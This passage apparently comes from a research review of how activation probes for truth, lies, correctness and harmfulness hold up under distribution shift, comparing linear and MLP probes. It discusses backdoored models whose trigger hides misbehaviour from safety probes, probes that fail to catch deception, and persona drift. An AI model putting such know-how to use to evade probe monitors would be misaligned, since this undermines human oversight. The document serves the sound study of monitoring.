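A domain-specific truth direction might encode spurious features of the statements rather than truth. Ying and colleagues had another language model write most of their statements, and they note that this may have introduced such features. One way to check is to test how well a classifier can tell true statements from false ones without the model's activations.

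Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the wording of the Marks and Tegmark datasets, using only counts of short sequences of letters and words. The training datasets and tests were the same as for the published probes. The table gives accuracies for the wording classifiers and for the published probes on two sizes of Llama-2. Chance is 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
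|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons with "larger" and "smaller" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities' countries, affirmative and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities' countries, affirmative only | The same, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Number comparisons with "larger" only | The same with "smaller" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The results in the top two rows strengthen Marks and Tegmark's case. The wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have used something the model added.

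The bottom two rows make the failures harder to interpret. The negated city dataset repeats every city-country pair from the affirmative one with the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorised which pairs were true will mislabel them. Number comparisons have an even simpler cue, since a sentence that begins with a large number is usually true if it continues "is larger than" and false if it continues "is smaller than". The 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 is close to the 0.00 from wording alone, so it may have learned the size of the first number rather than truth.

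The probes in the top two rows learned from both versions of each sentence, which makes these cues useless.

Wording can also explain some high probe scores within a single dataset. The wording classifiers were near chance on most of the datasets, but they reached 0.99 and 0.97 on the two sets of number comparisons, so a probe score of 0.99 on those two sets is almost no evidence about the model.

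Garg proposes reporting every probe score relative to a floor, which simple inputs already achieve, and a ceiling, which is the best that the full input allows:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the transfer from numbers to translations, with a ceiling of 1, this gives (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. The ceiling matters because a distribution shift can lower it. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, for which the ceiling can be calculated exactly. Under a shift, the ceiling for one internal quantity fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the new data contained less information about the answer. The probes' R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but they recovered 78% of the available range before the shift and 82% after it, so the lower R² is not evidence of a damaged representation.

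In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained each linear probe to detect a model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history, with 12 facts in each), and every probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. However, every lie came from a prompt that set up a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the game rather than the lies.

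### Uncertainty about an answer

Related probes predict whether a model's own answer is correct, so that users know when to doubt it. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 such probes and tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. They scored each probe by how much average answer quality rises as one discards the answers it rates least likely to be correct. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 is chance, and negative scores are worse than chance.

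The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with the probe that held up best overall, a small neural network trained on middle-layer activations. Every case used the same amount of training data.

| Probe trained on | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A mixture of nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
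| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No training: the probability the model gave its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the model's own probability beat this probe as soon as the training data came from anywhere else.

To find out why, Stacey and colleagues fitted a linear regression restricted to two directions. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.54 when they fitted the regression on TriviaQA itself, 0.26 when they fitted it on the mixture of other datasets, and 0.27 when they fitted it on a different task. On PubMedQA, which has longer answers to medical questions, the corresponding correlations were 0.35, −0.07 and −0.09. Linear probes still worked when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the information was still present, but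 its direction differed between datasets, as in the example with geography, logic and flattery.

Probe design choices that made little difference within a dataset made a large difference across tasks. Using the last layer instead of a middle one lowered the score for short answers from 0.63 to 0.54 when the probe was trained on the same dataset, but from 0.35 to −0.14 when it was trained on several datasets for a different task. The fitting method also mattered. In a smaller comparison averaged over two models, linear regression on the same activations scored 0.26 on a different task when fitted by gradient descent, but 0.05 when the weights were solved for exactly. Both probes are linear, so linearity can't explain the difference.

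Some of the apparent change in direction may come from the labels. Stacey and colleagues mostly used an automatic measure of factual consistency to grade long answers. When they used this measure for both training and testing, a probe's score on PubMedQA was 0.39 after training on PubMedQA and 0.04 after training on the mixture. When another language model graded the answers for both training and testing, the scores were 0.69 and 0.31. A probe trained on PubMedQA with the language model's grades but tested there against the automatic measure scored −0.08. The two grading methods defined different concepts, so no probe could be expected to track both.

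### Correct programs and correct verdicts

Code gives cleaner labels, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models write programs and then judge them with a single Yes or No. They trained linear probes to predict either whether the program was correct or whether the model's verdict on it was correct. They then tested the probes on a different programming language or a different benchmark. Among the benchmarks, LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench consists of practical tasks that use software libraries.

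| Model and target | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, verdict | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.699 | 0.480 |
| gpt-oss-20b, verdict | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.478 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, program | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.844 | 0.656 |
| gpt-oss-20b, program | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.793 | 0.575 |

The probes for verdicts weakened in a new language and fell to about chance on the new benchmark. For gpt-oss, the probe may have done little more than detect whether the verdict was Yes or No, which stopped being informative when the model's pattern of mistakes changed. On LiveCodeBench, about 80% of the model's programs passed their tests, but it accepted only 45%. Most of its mistakes were rejections of good programs, so a Yes was far more likely to be right than a No. Treating every Yes as right and every No as wrong would give an AUROC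 of about 0.81, close to the probe's 0.829. On BigCodeBench, 46% passed and the model accepted 43%. The same rule would score about 0.47 there, almost exactly the probe's score.

Campos and colleagues also tried to find the part of the activation that determines the verdict. They searched for six directions where copying an activation's components from one example to another would also transfer the Yes or No verdict. A probe that measured how firmly these six directions encoded a verdict scored 0.728 on new languages for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe. Random sets of six directions scored 0.48 to 0.61, so the gain did not come from using fewer dimensions. But the method produced no such gain for gpt-oss, and it did not transfer reliably between benchmarks for either model.

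Probes for program correctness did better on the new benchmark. The score of 0.656 for Qwen3-Coder is close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself. But much of this success came from recognising hard problems. A probe that detects difficulty can rank programs well across a whole benchmark, because most attempts at hard problems fail. The probes were little help in choosing between two solutions to the same problem. Among programs written for the same problem, the AUROC in a new language was between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method the researchers tried.

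## Linear and nonlinear probes compared on the same activations

Most of the truth probes that failed in new domains were linear, so we can't tell from those failures whether a nonlinear probe would have done better. To find out, researchers have to train both kinds on the same activations and test both on the same new data. Few studies do this, and most compare the two on held-out examples from the training dataset, which gives only weak evidence about extrapolation.

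### What flexibility can gain and lose

An MLP probe's extra flexibility does harm if the probe learns cues that hold in only one dataset. Suppose that in the training data, long answers are usually right on science questions and usually wrong on history questions, but neither length nor subject alone predicts correctness. A linear probe gains nothing from these two features. An MLP can learn the combination, and will then make mistakes on new data where it no longer holds. ReLU networks also need training data that cover all directions to extrapolate even a linear function reliably.

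But a linear probe can miss information altogether, as it did with black and white pieces in the Othello model. Both linear and nonlinear probes can also learn simpler cues, such as answer length when long answers are usually wrong whatever the subject.

Researchers often use a *control task*, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, to check how readily a probe memorises. They give every word a random label, train the same probe on these labels, and subtract its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) treats a smaller difference for the MLP than for the linear probe as a sign that the extra capacity captures spurious correlations. A smaller difference doesn't imply this, because it can arise when the MLP is simply better at fitting random labels. For example, if the linear probe reaches 93% on the real labels and 40% on the random ones, while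 the MLP reaches 95% and 60%, the difference is 53 points for the linear probe and 35 for the MLP, even though the MLP is better at the real task. The MLP's accuracy on random labels only shows that it could have memorised the words when trained on the real ones.

### Detecting a model's own wrong answers

M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, compared linear and nonlinear probes on new datasets, using three small language models (Gemma-2-2b, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B). For each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions, they sampled 32 answers from each model, kept the distinct ones, and marked an answer correct if it roughly matched the reference. They trained every probe on TriviaQA alone, then applied it unchanged to HaluEval and to PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

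To stop the probes from relying on cues such as the length of an answer, the researchers added "True" or "False" after the answer and had the probes judge whether that word was correct.

| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "True" | Agrees |
| Correct | "False" | Disagrees |
| Wrong | "True" | Disagrees |
| Wrong | "False" | Agrees |

All four cases were equally common in training. Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones had the label "agrees", so neither the answer's length nor the added word could predict the label on its own.

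The nonlinear probe was an MLP with three hidden layers. The linear ones were logistic regression, the difference of means, and *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA). LDA starts from the difference of means but gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary for unrelated reasons:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. The table gives the AUROC of each probe on the new datasets.

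| Model and test set | MLP | LDA | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.667 | 0.616 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 0.653 | 0.558 | near chance | near chance |
| Llama, HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.633 | 0.597 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.649 | 0.589 |
| Qwen, HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.643 | 0.612 | 0.671 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.573 | 0.595 | 0.591 | 0.672 |

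The MLP scored highest in five of the six tests, though by only 0.007 for Qwen on HaluEval. It came last for Qwen on PopQA. The labels may partly explain this result, because the models often asked for clarification on PopQA and the matching procedure marked those replies as wrong. The difference of means scored highest on that test but only 0.541 on TriviaQA validation data, so anyone choosing a probe by its performance on familiar questions would have rejected it.

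In this study, the MLP scored higher than LDA on new data, but its score also dropped more. Averaged over the three models, the MLP fell from 0.726 on TriviaQA to 0.634 on PopQA, while LDA fell from 0.651 to 0.605. Which probe transfers better therefore depends on whether transfer is measured by the score on new data or by the size of the drop.

Bhandari and colleagues also trained MLPs on plain correct-or-wrong labels, using activations from the end of the answer. These MLPs did better on TriviaQA for Gemma and Llama, but worse in five of the six transfer tests (0.654 against 0.745 for Gemma on HaluEval, for example). The plain labels may have let the probes learn cues specific to TriviaQA. But the two set-ups also took activations from different tokens, which could explain some of the difference.

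### An exclusive-or in the labels

The four-case labels complicate the comparison between linear and nonlinear probes. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let t be 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The label is the product ct, an exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't detect unless the model has computed it. An MLP probe can compute the product itself, so it could outperform a linear probe even if the model encoded correctness entirely linearly. The linear probes did beat chance, so the models must have computed the product, at least partly.

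The same multiplication can bring back the cues that the balanced labels were meant to exclude. Suppose 70% of correct answers are short, but only 30% of wrong answers are. A probe that reports agreement for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False" will be right 70% of the time. An MLP can learn this rule from length and the added word, but a linear probe can't unless the model has already combined the two. The balanced labels may therefore protect linear probes from such cues better than they protect MLPs.

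Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their MLPs may be computing an exclusive-or and may still be vulnerable to confounds. One could test for the exclusive-or by fitting one linear probe to the examples ending in "True" and another to those ending in "False". Within each group, the label is either correctness or its reverse, so the probe doesn't need to compute an exclusive-or. If the MLPs no longer outperformed the linear probes, their lead would have come from the labels.

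The researchers applied the probes to the end of the answer, without adding a word. For Gemma, the MLP scored 0.703 and the best linear probe scored 0.639. For Llama, the MLP was no better than chance, while LDA and the difference of means both scored about 0.56. No probe worked for Qwen.

### How many dimensions transfer needs

In another test on Gemma, Bhandari and colleagues kept only the k directions in which the TriviaQA activations varied most and retrained the MLP on those. The table shows how much of the full probe's advantage over chance remained.

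| Directions kept (of 2,304) | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 97% | 102% |
| 128 | 90% | 98% | 77% |
| 64 | 85% | 95% | 56% |
| 32 | 82% | 86% | 26% |
| 16 | 72% | 75% | near chance |

Transfer to PopQA needed about 256 directions, whereas 16 to 64 preserved most of the signal on HaluEval. Someone who tested only on TriviaQA and HaluEval would have concluded that a few dozen were enough.

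The results are compatible with a single direction for correctness, provided it lies mostly where the activations vary little, so the test doesn't establish that the signal has 256 dimensions. A single direction can have a small component along each of the 256 directions of greatest variation. If those components are equal, keeping 64 of them keeps only a quarter of its squared length.

### The case for a single direction

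Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that one such direction accounts for most of the signal and that complex probes are unnecessary. They ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on prepared answers, some factual and some hallucinated, from three datasets. Scoring activations along the difference of means gave an average AUROC of 0.834. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights reached 0.952, and an MLP scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

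They attribute most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 to the difficulty of estimating Σ. With about 4,000 dimensions, the matrix has eight million distinct entries, too many to estimate accurately from a few thousand examples. *Shrinkage*, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix, raised LDA to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap. If this explanation is right, an MLP may beat a linear probe only because the linear probe was fitted badly.

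In another of their experiments, removing the difference of means from the activations lowered detection to 0.499. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same would happen to linear probes on almost any dataset. Logistic regression can't do better than a constant guess once both classes have the same mean. Training an MLP on the remaining activations would have been a more informative test.

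Bhandari and colleagues checked whether poor estimation explained their results. Fitting LDA on 1.22 million examples instead of 20,000 raised its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.557 to 0.610 for Llama and from 0.599 to 0.632 for Qwen, closing 41% and 25% of the gap to the MLP. Shrinkage then added at most 0.010. Estimation error explained part of the MLP's lead, but most of the lead remained.

It is less clear that they found the best linear probe. Logistic regression trailed LDA by 0.03 to 0.04 on the TriviaQA validation data in all three models. That is odd with so much data, since both methods search for a single direction and logistic regression makes fewer assumptions. They also tuned the MLP's learning rate and batch size but kept the regularization penalty for logistic regression fixed.

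The strength of that penalty can determine which probe scores higher. On chat versions of their models, Lee and colleagues found that an MLP had an AUROC of 0.950, higher than logistic regression with a standard penalty (0.935) but lower than logistic regression with a penalty a thousand times stronger (0.957). Those scores are for data similar to the training data, but Stacey and colleagues found that the fitting method also matters under distribution shift.

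The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Lee and colleagues trained and tested their MLP within a single dataset. Their directions for different datasets were almost orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.12. When they applied a direction fitted on prepared answers to answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written itself, the AUROC fell to 0.477, from the linear probe's 0.943 on prepared answers. So this signal, too, was easy to detect within one dataset but did not transfer. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to prepared answers and note that Liang and Wang found that MLPs did better on freely generated text.

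### Few training examples

Linear probes tend to do better when labelled examples are scarce. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, probed six language models for the misconception behind a wrong answer to a mathematics question, such as rounding down instead of up. They had 565 examples of 23 misconceptions and tested on topics absent from training. The linear probe matched or beat the MLP in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples labelled with the concept each question required, the MLP scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1.

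The number of examples is the obvious explanation, but the datasets also differed in other ways. The larger one held out new questions rather than new topics, so the shift was milder. It also had only 3,846 distinct questions, because each one appeared with four wrong answers. On the smaller dataset, scores varied by up to 0.09 between test splits, while the two probes never differed by more than 0.024.

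Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, trained probes to grade student essays on seven writing prompts and tested them on an eighth. In three models, linear regression with a penalty on large weights beat an MLP with 256 hidden units. The MLP did about as well as linear regression on the overall grade and on content, the two traits with the most training data, but much worse on the other traits. Every prompt had grades for content, whereas only four of the eight had grades for organisation or for conventions such as spelling. Chi and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head (one of many components that work in parallel within a layer) and reported whichever head did best on the test essays. Picking the best of up to a thousand heads in this way inflates the scores of both kinds of probe.

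In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), MLP probes rarely detected hallucinations much better than linear probes did in English, Hindi or a mixture of the two. They did much worse in several conditions where one class had few examples, probably because they overfitted.

The differences between linear and nonlinear probes are often negligible. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared a linear probe with an MLP on medical facts written in four styles, from textbook prose to colloquial speech. The MLP averaged 0.763 and the linear probe 0.741. Their confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style.

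### Predicting success before the model answers

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using its activations before it had written anything. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the linear probe's average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, where a nonlinear probe (an MLP) scored 0.76. The researchers suggest that long reasoning makes the signal nonlinear without destroying it.

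The scores for the separate tests at high effort don't support this well.

| Test | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe did better on MATH and GSM8K, which together have thousands of test questions. The MLP's whole advantage comes from AIME, which has 30. The model solved 93% of those, so both AIME scores depend on how each probe ranked the two questions the model got wrong.

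When the target was the model's success rate over repeated attempts, the MLP did worse than the linear probe. At high effort, the MLP's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the true rates, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. The linear probe also did better in all six comparisons on programming problems, with 458 training examples. For one small coding model, it scored 0.91 and the MLP scored 0.56.

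### Shifted images and the choice of layer

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, compared linear and MLP probes on image networks, using test images with blur, fog, noise and similar corruptions. The MLP was more accurate in 13 of 16 comparisons across two networks, two datasets and four layers, and its average advantage over all 16 was 0.8 percentage points. The probes were trained on corrupted images, although the networks were not, so the comparison measures how much information about the corrupted images each probe could extract, not whether either probe transferred to them.

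The choice of layer often mattered more than whether the probe was linear or nonlinear. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a linear probe on an earlier layer of one network scored 75.7%, compared with 70.3% on the last layer.

Uselis and Oh also trained linear probes only on ordinary data and tested them on groups that were rare in training. In a set of celebrity portraits where hair colour correlated with gender, accuracy on the worst group was 56% with the last layer and 82% with an earlier one. They chose the layer using labelled examples from the shifted data, which someone facing an unexpected shift would not have. The two probes in the gpt-oss and Llama comparisons also often used different layers, because researchers usually choose the best layer for each probe separately.

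### Encodings that no probe can learn

Some information may be inaccessible to any probe, however flexible. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, considers a model that misbehaves on a hidden set of inputs selected by a *pseudorandom function*. Such a function uses a secret key to turn each input into a string of bits, and without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish its output from random bits. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever the first bit is 1. Haralambiev proves that no efficient algorithm can learn from a feasible number of examples to predict the misbehavior on new inputs noticeably better than chance.

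Suppose, for contradiction, that a learner predicts the misbehaviour with 60% accuracy. Given an unknown function that is either pseudorandom or truly random, we label some inputs with the first bit of its output, train the learner on them, and test it on fresh inputs. If the function is truly random, the fresh labels are random too and the learner gets 50%. If it is pseudorandom, the learner gets 60%. This difference would let us distinguish the two kinds of function, which no efficient procedure can do. An MLP could represent the pseudorandom function, but no efficient procedure could find the right weights from examples.

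The theorem assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but no one has proved it.

The extension from inputs to activations is much weaker. Haralambiev argues that the theorem covers probes because activations can be computed efficiently from the input, but that computation uses the model's weights, which contain the key. A network that acts on the hidden bit must compute it somewhere, and a probe on the right layer could read it. The proof treats the network as a black box. Haralambiev only conjectures that the result holds when the probe has access to the network's internals, which would require weights that obscure what the network computes.

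Ordinary concepts are far easier to recognise than membership in a pseudorandom set. A person can tell from the text whether a sentence is in French or a request concerns explosives, but membership in a pseudorandom set looks random to anyone without the key. In Haralambiev's own experiment, the models turned hostile when asked about losing weight, a topic that is also easy to recognise from the text. The theorem gives no reason to prefer linear probes for such concepts, and Haralambiev accepts that nonlinear probes may succeed on simpler triggers where linear ones fail.

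### Why the comparisons disagree

The table orders five of the comparisons roughly by the number of training examples.

| Task | Training examples | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student misconceptions | About 450 | New topics | Linear at least as good in 11 of 12 |
| Success on programming problems | 458 | Same benchmark | Linear ahead in 6 of 6 |
| Hallucinations in prepared answers | 3,300 to 16,000 | Same datasets | Within 0.002 in 9 of 9 |
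| Concepts in mathematics questions | About 12,300 | New questions, same dataset | MLP ahead in 12 of 12 |
| A model's own wrong answers | 643,000 to 1.22 million | New datasets | MLP ahead in 5 of 6 |

MLPs do better with more training examples, as expected, since they have more weights to fit. But the study with the most data also has labels that contain an exclusive-or, so its result can't be attributed to the amount of data alone. The studies also differ in the type of shift. Only the essay study and the study of models' own answers tested both probes on a clearly different set of prompts or questions, and their results favoured different probes. A better experiment would train both probes on the same labels at several sample sizes, tune the regularization penalty for each, and test them all on the same new domains.

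Even if an MLP probe clearly outperforms a linear probe, that does not prove that the model's encoding is nonlinear. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), an MLP probe for spatial relations in CLIP's early layers scored up to 0.214, higher than a linear probe. The same MLP scored 0.218 on a *bag of words*, which records only which words the text contains and uses nothing from CLIP's layers. The early layers are still close to the raw word vectors, so the MLP had probably combined the words itself.

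## Directions when the conversation or the model changes

A probe can misclassify a question it previously classified correctly because different text now precedes the question or because the developer has retrained the model, even though the subject matter is the same. Like the truth-probe experiments, nearly all studies of these shifts track a linearly decodable concept without comparing it to a nonlinearly encoded one.

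### One question at different points in a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues ran their main experiments on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using sets of yes/no questions for which "yes" was right half the time. They gave the model each question with both answers in turn and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers, using only generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. To follow the probe over a conversation, they computed a margin:

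margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the non-factual one, and the sum runs over all questions in the set. The margin is negative when non-factual answers score higher overall. Shifting both answers' scores equally doesn't change the margin, so a badly placed threshold can't make it negative.

In the first test, the user declared an "opposite day", and two example exchanges followed in which the model gave inverted answers. The margin on held-out generic questions shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A probe for ethical answers inverted in the same way. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%.

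Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which normally matches the facts. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by the facts, and refitted the probe. In the earlier notation, if a is the truth and b is −1 on opposite day and 1 otherwise, the expected answer is ab, and training on both values of b separates a from ab.

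They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The refitted probe's margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but it turned negative on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The accuracy of the model's answers changed in much the same way.

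| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is cleaner than the one on machine consciousness, where people disagree about the right answers to some questions. The inversion appeared in nearly all the layers where the probe worked on generic questions. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one.

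### Whether the encoding moved

The conversation may have changed how the network encodes truth, so that the vector for "true" now points elsewhere. Alternatively, the direction may have kept its meaning but always encoded what the model's character would believe, rather than truth, much as the Othello network encoded "mine" rather than "black". The refit doesn't rule this out, because someone playing opposite day still knows the facts and inverts them on purpose, whereas the chakras enthusiast presents its claims as true.

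The controls mostly favour the role explanation. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. It hardly moved after a story, presented as fiction, about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved it more, but much less than the conversations did. When the user announced that the chakras conversation had been an evaluation and the model criticised its own replies, the margin recovered substantially but stayed below zero. A conversation that Gemma itself produced gave a similar inversion, so who wrote the text mattered little.

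The truth can also remain readable from a model's activations when a probe inverts. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), models played a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but report its opposite to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either. In a Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. The same probe would have an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, which is always the opposite of the truth on those trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 for truth on the same activations.

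A probe trained on both kinds of trial may still fail on a third. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, Jayabahu's mixed probe, applied unchanged, fell to 0.282, while a probe refitted on the new task reached 1.000. Lampinen's refitted probe may have failed on chakras for a similar reason. One could test this by training a probe on questions about chakras from both before and after the conversation, then checking whether it can still recover the facts afterwards.

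A convincing role is not enough to change a truth probe's scores much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then applied a truth probe to falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim that an aether transmits light. The model gave the character's identity every time, but the probe scored these falsehoods only slightly higher than comparable ones the character would have rejected. Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers raised their scores by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In Lampinen's scripts, the model's earlier turns already contained claims about the topic, whereas a prompt about Darwin mainly describes a person. That might explain the difference in results, but the studies also used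 different models and training data.

In at least one model, a probe's score seems to depend on what the model has already said. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) fitted a probe for correctness to a model's first answers and kept it fixed as the user replied. When Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions, although the answer was no more correct. A more flexible MLP probe showed the same pattern. On four of the other models, the pattern did not replicate on held-out questions.

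There is also evidence that the encoding changes to some extent with context. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, computed the difference between a model's activations for true and false completions of a statement, with and without a relevant passage before it. The two vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but never coincided. In three of four models, they moved apart again in later layers when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. However, each vector comes from a single statement, so it includes much that a probe fitted to many statements would average out.

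Neither explanation fits all of these results. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation, which better accounts for how quickly the margin reversed in their conversations. Under either explanation, an operator using the probe to detect falsehoods would be misled.

### Steering at different turns

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether steering keeps its effect over a conversation. They fitted a new direction that predicted, at the token just before the answer, whether the right answer was "Yes". Adding this direction made the model more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer no after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, it had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

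A fixed steering vector therefore can't be relied on to have the same effect each time, and testing it in one long conversation doesn't establish what it will do in another. But the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction from the earlier tests, because that direction came from a different token.

### Context that leaves the answer unchanged

Probes have a better record when the surrounding text changes but the right answer does not. In Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari's *Legible Failures* (2026), each prompt paired eight nouns with eight actions, added distracting text, and asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. A linear probe, trained once and then kept fixed, predicted the action from the model's activations. The probe's confidence counted in favour of the model's answer if the two agreed and against it if they disagreed. The table shows how much better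 this score detected errors than the model's own confidence did, averaged over six models.

| Change to the prompts | Average gain in AUROC | Models with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 6 of 6 |
| New nouns and actions | 0.110 | 6 of 6 |
| New distracting prose | 0.104 | 6 of 6 |
| Different amount of interference | 0.086 | 6 of 6 |
| New words and new prose | 0.074 | 5 of 6 |
| Different interference and new prose | 0.073 | 5 of 6 |

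The average over the three single changes is 0.100. The gain is measured against the model's own confidence, which may also have become less reliable, so the probe's absolute accuracy may have fallen further than the table indicates. The task is also artificial, with one-word answers that the prompt supplies.

The probes did much worse when a later instruction replaced the original pairing. On the updated trials that one small model got wrong, a probe recovered the current action only slightly more often than random guessing among the actions in the prompt. This fits Lampinen's results, in which the margin held for generic questions but not for questions related to the conversation. However, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even context irrelevant to a sentence's truth can move the sentence considerably along a truth direction.

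### Directions in a retrained model

Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was a *distilled* model, trained on reasoning that a stronger model had written, and the other was the developer's chat model. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless requests with harmful ones in similar words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos also measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each model, and the angle between that direction and the base model's.

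| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUROC | Chat: rotation | Chat: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 35° | 0.875 | 34° | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35° | 0.897 | 24° | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31° | 0.903 | 17° | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 31° | 0.942 | 17° | 0.938 |

The angle of rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. The rotation also wasn't specific to harmfulness, since directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts under distillation.

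Other kinds of retraining degrade probes more. In Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), storing a model's weights at lower precision rarely affected its probes, but after fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of cases lost at least 0.05 AUROC. The loss also depended on the concept. Across all updates, 57% of cases lost that much when the probe detected private information, compared with 8% when it distinguished requests a model should refuse from ones that only resemble them. Some of the disagreement with Tsatsos may arise because Duan tested six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the training prompts. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there along a different direction.

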